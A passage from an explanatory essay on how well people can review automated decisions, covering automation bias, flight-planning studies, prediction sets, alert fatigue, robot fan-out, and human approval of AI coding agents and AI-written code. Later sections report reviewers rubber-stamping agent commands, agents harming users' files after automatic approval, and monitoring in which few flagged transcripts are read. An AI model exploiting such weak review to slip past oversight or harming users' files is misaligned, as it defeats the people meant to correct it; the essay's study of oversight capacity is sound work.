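A simulator can reproduce the mental demands of a job, but it rarely puts the participant at risk. A student who misses a gauge or a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine in a simulator goes home unharmed. Experiments may therefore underestimate how carefully people check automated advice when a mistake could kill someone or end a career.

Experiments may also overestimate how carefully people check. In the 1999 experiment the aid made twelve errors in about 67 minutes, while someone who works with a good system may not see an error for months. The students also knew that researchers were recording what they did, whereas most officials approve most files with nobody watching.

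People can also stop noticing real stakes when they face them constantly. A hospital pharmacist may approve potentially lethal drugs all day and can't treat each approval as an emergency. If every decision is grave, none stands out as the one to check twice. Short experiments that compare a risky scenario with a safe one can't detect this effect, because participants notice a contrast that may be missing from the job.

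It isn't clear which of these differences is larger. Laboratory results are better evidence that capable people can follow wrong advice, even with the right answer in front of them, than of how often this happens at work.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make an error later ignore or override it, even when it performs better than they do. Studies of automation bias are a poor guide to how common this is. Romeo and Conti, for example, selected studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so their review can't show whether people accept too much or too little advice overall.

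Rejecting good automated advice also does more harm when the stakes are high. Suppose a program recommends the right drug dose for 98 of every 100 patients, and a doctor working alone gets it right for 90. A doctor who is too nervous to use the program will give the wrong dose to ten patients instead of two. If the drug is dangerous, those extra errors could kill patients. Doctors may well be most nervous about using the program with dangerous drugs, because they don't want to tell a family that they left the decision to a computer.

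Careful checking also takes time, which people often don't have when the stakes are highest. An ambulance crew with a bleeding patient can lose a minute checking a route that was already correct. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on how often the routing program is wrong and how the delay affects the patient, and the crew will rarely know either.

A fair test of vigilance has to include correct advice as well as wrong advice. If an experiment counted only the errors caught, a person who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

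## How does the number of options affect a person's judgement of automated advice?

The time a person needs to check automated advice depends partly on how many options they have to compare. Checking one recommended route is quicker than comparing eight, but a person who sees only one may never find out that a better one exists.

### Choosing a response and comparing plans

In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman measured how quickly people react when any one of several signals might appear and each has its own response, such as a particular key. The Hick-Hyman law gives the average reaction time as

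RT = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1).

Here *n* is the number of equally likely alternatives, *a* is the time taken by everything except choosing, such as seeing the light and moving a finger, and *b* is the time added whenever *n* + 1 doubles. The 1 accounts for the person's uncertainty about whether a signal will appear. If *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds, choosing among seven responses takes 0.65 seconds and choosing among fifteen takes 0.8 seconds.

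The law covers people who already know which response goes with which signal. A dispatcher who compares unfamiliar routes has to work out the consequences of each. Comparing eight routes on five attributes, such as time, fuel, storms, traffic and passengers' connections, takes 40 judgements, or two minutes at three seconds each. Sixteen routes would take four minutes. The three seconds is an assumption, and it is too short if the dispatcher has to open a weather map for each judgement.

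People rarely make all 40 judgements. In 1972, Amos Tversky described a common shortcut called elimination by aspects, in which a person drops every option that fails on one criterion, then applies the next criterion to the rest. If half the routes fail each time, the dispatcher makes 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 judgements and finishes in 42 seconds. But the best route may fail on the first criterion and be dropped before the dispatcher judges it on the others.

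### Is a long list bad in itself?

A long list might also make people choose badly or give up, an effect psychologists call choice overload. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers were more likely to buy jam after seeing a display of six flavours than one of 24.

Offering people more options doesn't reliably cause choice overload, in which they become less likely to choose or less satisfied with their choice. When Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined the results of 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of offering more options was close to zero, although individual results varied a lot. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman concluded in a 2015 meta-analysis that overload is more likely when, for example, the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want.

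Those conditions could easily apply to a dispatcher with eight unfamiliar routes. But most of this research is about consumers, and it measures outcomes such as whether they buy something and how satisfied they are afterwards. A choice between jams has no wrong answer, so the meta-analyses can't show whether people catch more errors with a short list, and they don't support a maximum number of options for a safety display.

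An automated suggestion can also give a person more options to consider. Flyways, software that proposes routes to airline dispatchers, often suggests ones they might not have considered, according to the trade magazine Aerospace America. When dispatchers reject a proposal, the software prompts them for a reason. Such a suggestion is useful if dispatchers add it to the routes they are already considering, but risky if they stop looking for others because of it.

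### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how a computer's suggestion affects a pilot's own search. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to decide how to change a flight's route because of storms. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool and asked the pilots to think aloud.

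With the sketching version, pilots drew a route on a map point by point, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes. The constraints version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route from the start, which avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. Every pilot could see the same weather data and try other routes.

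| Pilots, out of 10, who | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned routes in more than one direction, case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| The same, case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| The same, case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Chose the computer's route in case 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Chose the computer's poor route in case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Most of those with a computer-generated route accepted it, while six of the ten who sketched their own stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues attributed this difference to how the pilots viewed the map. Pilots who sketched a route had to zoom in to draw each leg, and the close-up showed how near the shorter path came to the storm. That made them wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Those who looked at a finished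 route on a national map mostly saw that it missed the storm and didn't examine it further.

All the routes in that case were reasonable, so the extra caution had no measurable benefit. The researchers hadn't predicted that caution. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts but, like the pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty in the scenario they had designed.

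The computer clearly helped in the second case, between Oakland and Joliet. The southern gap in the storms looked easier, but it had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints tool went north, as did all ten with the automatic suggestion.

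### When the computer's plan was poor

The third case, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to make the computer suggest a poor route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. A western route was better because summer storms in Texas change quickly and these two could have merged. The constraints tool also produced the eastern route if a pilot asked for no turbulence or rain, but the western one if the pilot allowed a little of each.

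Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with three who had the constraints tool and one who only sketched. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment for NASA, that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. With groups of ten, a difference at least as large as four pilots to one would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence on its own.

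Before choosing, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion also planned routes in another direction, more than in either other group, so they didn't simply accept the first route they saw. Several planned the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They had no third plan, so they went back to the computer's. One of them later told the researchers that he preferred the western route he had turned down.

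The suggestion therefore seems to have distorted the comparison more than it shortened the search. The western route had to pass a test that wasn't applied to the eastern route, which was already on the screen. This is elimination by aspects, in which people reject options that fail a chosen criterion, but here the pilot falls back on a default. A pilot can reason this way even while working hard. Asking him to consider more alternatives might not help unless he also asks what could go wrong with the suggested route.

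Sketching did not reliably protect pilots from mistakes. One pilot drew the eastern route himself leg by leg, always heading for the next point that looked safest, and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots in the study planned the first part of the flight using the forecast map instead of the current one, apparently without realising it.

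In the last case, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the experts disagreed. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2 percent more fuel, but the storm was moving toward the northern route. Seven pilots with the automatic suggestion chose the northern route, which the computer recommended, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference too small to mean much. A third of all the pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra fuel. A recommendation includes a judgement about how much safety is worth, so a pilot may reasonably reject it even if all the facts behind it are correct.

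The second and third cases can be combined to compare the automatic version's benefits with its harms. Suppose ordinary flights are like the second case, the computer gives poor advice on one flight in 100, and the differences between these small groups are real. The automatic version then saves four pilots in ten from a slower route on 99 flights and puts three more in ten on a dangerous route on the other flight. It does more good than harm only if the dangerous route is less than about 130 times as bad as the slower one. Losing eight minutes is a minor nuisance, while flying into a severe thunderstorm could kill everyone on board. But most pilots who take a risky route will land safely or change course again, so it is hard to say whether the dangerous route is more than 130 times as bad.

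The experiment varied who proposed the routes and when, but not how many routes were listed. As a remedy, Layton and colleagues suggested listing the best route on each side of the storm, so that pilots would need to look at the weather to choose between the two. They warned that pilots might fixate on the list and miss a better route outside it.

### Does it help to think first?

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a later, identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reported on the dispatchers and pilots together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They found that a suggestion early in a person's work on a problem can change how that person understands the situation as well as how they compare solutions. They concluded that when the computer's limits lead to a poor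 recommendation, this influence can push people strongly towards a poor decision.

An obvious response is to hide the suggestion until the person has thought about the problem. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder write in *Weasel* that this appeared to help in the flight-planning work, and they tested it on a different task. Eighteen members of the US armed forces listed the ways an enemy might position its troops. A program called Weasel generated its own list of two to eight possibilities, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, the program's list left out every plan in which the enemy guarded all the approaches.

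Each participant worked through three scenarios, each in a different way. In one, they wrote a list and then chose between it and Weasel's. In another, they wrote a list and revised it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list before writing their own. Two evaluators scored the results. Weasel improved the scores overall, mostly by helping the less experienced participants, who nearly caught up with the experts. Even its incomplete list did not lower the average score.

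Some participants nevertheless copied the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one sentence and five in the next, while only one participant left out the same plans when working by hand. Four of the five had written their own list first, but two of the three methods began that way, so we would expect three or four out of five even if the order made no difference. One of those methods also made participants choose between whole lists, so anyone who preferred the rest of Weasel's list had to accept its omission as well.

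Thinking first could still help, since there were so few cases, but it can't be relied on. Three of the five participants who copied the omission were experts, although only five of all 18 participants were experts. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation. This is plausible if people can add to the list, as most of these participants could. But an omission is harder to notice than a bad item, because nothing on the screen is wrong.

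### Wrong advice and wrong facts

A system could report the situation without recommending anything, for example by showing a pilot where the storms are and letting the pilot choose the route. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared these approaches in an air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some people received status information about an aircraft's identity, some received a recommendation and some received both. When the automated information was wrong, performance suffered less among people who had only the status information than among those who had a recommendation.

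Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task, in which 18 participants matched enemy targets with friendly units. One kind of automation only organised the relevant information, and three others also recommended what to do, each giving a different number of options. When the automation was right 80 percent of the time, its mistakes reduced participants' accuracy more if it gave recommendations than if it only organised information. When it was right 60 percent of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy in both cases.

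The difference at 80 percent is consistent with complacency, since people have less reason to check a system that is usually right. A person given only information still has to make the decision, and may notice while doing so that one fact doesn't fit the others. A recommendation combines the facts, a forecast and a trade-off between goals into one answer, so the person has to separate them to find the fault.

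However, facts help only if people look at them. The pilots who sketched their routes and flew into a headwind could have opened the wind display at any time. A status display also can't search through more routes than a pilot has time to draw, which was the computer's main advantage in the second flight-planning case.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared recommendations, which only propose an answer at the end of a decision, with continuous support, which helps pilots throughout it. The pilots' comments suggested that they wanted tools that help them gather information quickly. Such comments are a reasonable guide to which tools pilots will use, but they don't establish which tools help pilots catch errors.

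### Lists with a known chance of containing the answer

A designer has to decide how many options to list, from one recommendation to every possible option. A prediction set is a short list built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which tests a model on cases with known answers and uses its mistakes to decide how many options to include.

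Suppose a model assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, and a hospital wants lists of diagnoses that contain the correct one at least 90 percent of the time. The hospital runs the model on 99 past patients and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It then takes the 90th lowest score, because 90 percent of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.85, every future list will include each diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15 percent.

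A doctor can tell something about how uncertain the model is from the length of its list of diagnoses. If the model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, it lists two of them, but if it gives one diagnosis a probability of 97 percent, it lists only that one.

The guarantee holds only if future patients resemble past ones, and it is an average over all patients. A tool's list could include the right diagnosis for 95 percent of patients overall but miss it for half of those with a rare disease. The guarantee also applies only to the list, so the doctor may still pick the wrong diagnosis from it.

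In a 2024 randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that are shorter for easy cases and longer for hard ones. The trial used three tasks, including recognising objects in images. People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to contain the right answer, so the benefit seems to come from adapting the length to each case.

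In 2024, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez asked whether people should be able to choose an answer outside the system's list of options. In a study of 2,751 people who classified images, those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could choose any answer. Being able to choose another answer helps only if people can tell when the list is missing the correct one, and participants apparently went outside the list too often when it contained the correct answer.

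That result is a problem for anyone who wants a person to catch the computer's errors. A person who must choose from a list that omits the right answer can't choose correctly, even after noticing the problem. In the third flight-planning case, all ten pilots would have had to choose a route between the storms if they had been limited to a list containing only the eastern route.

### Errors that a list creates

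Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez analysed this problem in another 2024 paper. They use the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of the list of options. The system can cause this harm even if it raises average accuracy.

Suppose a person would classify 800 of 1,000 images correctly alone, and a system gives them a shortlist of possible answers for each image. For 50 images, the list leaves out the correct answer, and the person would have got 30 of those right alone. For the other 950, the list removes tempting wrong answers, so the person gets 860 right instead of 770. Total accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, but the person now gets 30 images wrong only because of the system.

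Nobody can observe the same person classifying the same image for the first time both with and without the list, so the researchers relied on an assumption. In its simplest form, it says that someone who would be right alone will also be right with any list that contains the correct answer. Under this assumption, a list causes harm only when it omits a correct answer that the person would have found alone. A designer can estimate how often that happens from people's unaided answers, then set the length of the lists to keep the harm below a chosen frequency. In data from real people, the researchers found that limiting this harm more tightly meant losing some accuracy.

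The simple assumption is hard to verify, and the flight-planning study gives a reason to doubt it outside image classification. A pilot who would have chosen the western route if it were the only one shown might reject it because the eastern one is also on the screen. The researchers also derived limits on the harm from a weaker assumption that experiments can check.

Their measure counts the errors the list causes but not their severity. If the 90 newly correct answers are mostly for harmless skin blemishes and the 30 new errors include several cancers, the system has made patients worse off while improving its accuracy. A hospital would need to weight each error by its consequences before deciding how short the list should be.

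A list can also help some groups more than others. In experiments published in 2025, Cresswell and colleagues found that prediction sets could widen the gap in accuracy between groups of cases, such as people of different ages or sexes. Making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every group widened the gap further, because groups for which the model is less accurate need longer lists to reach the same guarantee, and longer lists help less. Lists of similar length for each group produced a smaller gap.

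In most of these studies, people make a single classification with one correct answer, which is not much like planning a flight. In 2025, Straitouri and colleagues tested something closer to planning, a game in which people fought wildfires and an AI narrowed the actions available at each step. Players with the narrowed choice did much better than players without it, and slightly better than the AI alone. But the AI alone was also much better than the unaided players, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the AI's shortlist is poor.

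## How many automated decisions can one person review?

A doctor who judges one list of diagnoses well may judge it badly with two hundred more waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the total work of review as

*W* = *V* × *L*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period and *L* is the time it takes to review one properly. Reviewers keep up only while *W* is no larger than the time they have. An office that gets 200 cases a day and needs six minutes for each has 20 hours of reviewing to do, which is work for about three people.

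Growth in the number of cases and growth in the time each case takes compound. If the number of cases rises by 50 percent a year and each case takes 10 percent longer, the work rises by 65 percent a year. An office that starts with twice the reviewers it needs, and hires nobody, will run short of reviewers in about 17 months. After that, either a queue builds up or reviewers spend less time on each case.

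### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many similar robots one person can run at once, a number they call fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. Let *NT* be the neglect time, which is how long a robot can run unattended before it performs too badly, and let *IT* be the interaction time, which is how much attention it then needs. Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts *NT* + *IT* and occupies the operator for *IT* of that. An operator who does nothing else can therefore supervise

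(*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = 1 + *NT* / *IT*

robots. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten. If it needs three minutes of attention, the limit drops to four.

Measured values of fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, vary a lot. In a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task with a robot that could plan for itself, and 1.66 with one that couldn't. These numbers describe particular robots and tasks, so none is a general limit on human attention.

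The formula also assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one. In practice, several robots often need help at once. If ten robots run for random periods averaging nine minutes, and each then needs a random amount of attention averaging one minute, queueing theory predicts that a robot will wait about two minutes on average for the operator, even though the operator is idle about 17 percent of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy for between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait.

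In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula for waiting. They added the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy elsewhere (*WTQ*) and the time it waits because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help (*WTSA*):

fan-out = 1 + *NT* / (*IT* + *WTQ* + *WTSA*).

If each of these delays averages 30 seconds, the limit of ten robots in the earlier example falls to five. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulations, including the delays reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent, mostly because of lost awareness. The number fell by 36 percent even when the drones were so automated that the operator only had to handle exceptions.

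A reviewer also needs time to understand the situation before acting. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, added five seconds for this to its estimate for taking manual control, which was otherwise 33 seconds. Each drone needed some kind of attention about every 263 seconds. If every intervention had required manual control, the extra five seconds would have lowered the fan-out from about eight drones to about seven.

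Fan-out is more likely to overestimate how many decisions one person can review than how many robots one person can operate. A robot that needs help often stops, but a wrongly refused benefit claim looks like any other refusal. If nothing marks the wrong decisions, the reviewer has to check every decision or rely on another program to flag the suspicious ones.

### Why most alerts are false

If a system makes 1,000 decisions and 1 percent are wrong, a second program that flags 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones would flag 9 wrong decisions and about 50 right ones.

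| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Right decisions | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 flags, or about 15 percent, point to a real error. Right decisions are so much more common that a small percentage of them outnumbers nearly all the wrong ones. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong decisions that the program flags and *f* the share of right decisions that it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

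*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the original system makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the flags are correct. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong and the flagging program stays the same, fewer than 2 percent of flags are correct, yet the reviewer still gets about 51 flags instead of 58. Reducing false flags helps much more. In the original example, if the program flagged 1 percent of right decisions instead of 5 percent, almost half of its flags would be correct.

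### Dismissing alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts, depending on the study.

A high override rate can include many good decisions, because overriding a false alert is the right thing to do. In a 2018 hospital study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode about 73 percent of alerts, and experts who reviewed a sample of those overrides judged about 60 percent appropriate. The other 40 percent or so are worrying, and you can't tell how large that share is from the overall override rate.

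People may also respond to an unreliable alarm about as often as it is right. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found this pattern in most participants in a 1995 experiment. A reviewer who did this with the 58.5 flags above would investigate about 15 percent of them, or about nine flags. If they chose those flags at random, they would find only one or two of the nine flagged errors.

Repeated alerts seem to affect reviewers more than a heavy workload does. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. They found no evidence that general workload had a separate effect, so a hospital might gain more from removing repeated alerts than from giving each doctor fewer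 patients.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for simulated patients, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors. When the software failed to warn about a real problem, students missed it more often than students who had no software. When it gave a false warning, 66 percent followed it in simple cases and 52 percent in complex ones.

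Lyell and colleagues found that neither complexity nor interruptions made students more or less prone to automation bias. In a related paper from 2018, students who missed errors reported less mental effort than those who caught them. This counts against the idea that people follow bad advice only when they are overwhelmed. However, the experiments varied the difficulty of each case but not the number of cases waiting, so we can't tell from them how the students would do on their 80th prescription of the day.

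### Missing rare errors

People are worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

Some of those misses may have been accidental key presses, because people who repeatedly answer "no" get faster at it and may press the key before they have finished looking. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets in harder, baggage-like images, even when they could correct their answers.

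Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

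An official who checks a system with a 1 percent error rate is in a similar position to someone searching for a target that appears in 1 percent of images. The 30 percent miss rate for images doesn't carry over to files, but officials probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Seconds per case

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. The program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and company doctors signed off on denials where the two didn't match. Over two months in 2022, according to ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

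Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures and never denied anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. That is a fair point about severity, although a patient may still be left with the bill. If a mismatch between two codes doesn't need much medical judgement, as one could argue, then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the safety of the process depends on whether the list is right and whether patients appeal.

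In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers claimed that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

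The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't inspect the reviews to check which is right.

If the officers were right, reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, and around 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. Checking a target's sex could catch a woman the system had marked wrongly, but not a civilian man. More time would have helped only if the officer used it to look at different evidence. A strike also can't be reversed on appeal, as an insurance decision can.

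### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents that write software create the same problem for ordinary programmers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may be safe. So Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

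An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught six that the check had allowed, out of 116. A person who approved everything the check let through would have added very little protection.

The comparison should be treated with some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they owned. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem willing to object when they have one substantial proposal to consider instead of many small ones.

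Other evidence about permission requests is more limited but consistent with this. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three reported reading the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions had been approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the requests to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns vendors that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust.

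### How much work still needs a person?

An organisation could instead let an agent finish its work and have people review only part of it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how large that part would need to be. It used 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach a target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's.

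Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. One reason could be that one system's stated confidence matches its accuracy better than the other's. *The Checking Problem* (2026) describes a reviewer who starts with the answers a system is least sure about. If those are mostly the wrong ones, the reviewer can stop early. If the system is equally confident about everything, its confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose which answers to check.

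The exact shares depend on how often reviewers succeed, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed instead of measuring. A reviewer who never made a mistake could raise GPT-5.4 from 72.8 to 76 percent by checking a random 12 percent of cases. The reported figure is much higher, presumably because it allows for imperfect reviewers, the margin needed to pass a statistical test, or both. Even at 76 percent, nearly a quarter of the audits could still be wrong.

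### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

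| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These percentages don't show how much the totals changed. Because there were three times as many pull requests, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers were already doing as much careful review as they could.

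The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same author. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers did the job well. But engineers only reverse a change if somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which has unlimited budgets for AI tools.

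A company can respond by requiring approval from better-qualified people. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. These reviewers know more, but there are fewer of them to handle the growing workload.

Reviewers' habits also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Inline comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a longer queue more than slower reading.

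Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so these reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. They may have grown careless about AI code, or the AI code may have improved and needed fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think carelessness is the more likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality directly, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Is it better to glance at everything or check a few cases properly?

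AI companies have largely stopped trying to have people read everything their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The share of all activity that people review is far smaller.

Whether a few careful checks catch more errors than many quick ones depends on how bad the quick ones are. Let *q* be the chance that a glance catches an error, *d* the chance that a careful check catches it and *r* the share of cases the reviewer has time to check carefully. If the reviewer picks cases at random, careful checking catches more errors only if

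*r* × *d* > *q*.

A reviewer with 500 minutes for 1,000 decisions can spend 30 seconds on each or ten minutes on each of 50 chosen at random. If the careful checks catch 90 percent of the errors in the sample, they catch about 4.5 percent of all errors. Checking every decision quickly finds more individual errors as long as it catches more than that. Anthropic's testers would have passed this threshold easily at the start of a session, when they caught 17 percent, but only narrowly after 50 requests, when they caught 5 percent.

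A quick glance can't catch some errors, though. If a benefits program uses the wrong income limit and the screen doesn't show the limit, a reviewer who only glances at each case will miss the error every time. Careful checks can find such a fault, and finding it once is enough to correct every case it affected. If the fault affects 1 percent of decisions, a reviewer who properly checks 50 random cases a day has about a 36 percent chance of finding it on the first day and a 90 percent chance within five days. The random sample also provides an estimate of how often the system is wrong, which quick approvals can't.

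A careful check has to target specific faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident but missed defects that raised no alarm. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

Choosing cases by their flags also gives a reviewer many more errors to catch. In the earlier example, 50 random decisions contain half an error on average, but 50 flagged ones contain nearly eight, even though most of the flags are false. So even a reviewer who is tired of false alarms may do best to keep reading flagged cases.

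Sampling offers little protection to people whose cases aren't picked. This may be acceptable for a small overpayment that an office can correct next month, but not for an eviction or an air strike. If there isn't time to check every case that serious properly, the only safe option is to decide fewer of them. Sampling also tends to miss rare faults. Fifty randomly chosen transcripts will almost certainly include a fault that occurs in one in ten, but have only about a 5 percent chance of including one that occurs in one in a thousand.

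## How much time does a person need to intervene?

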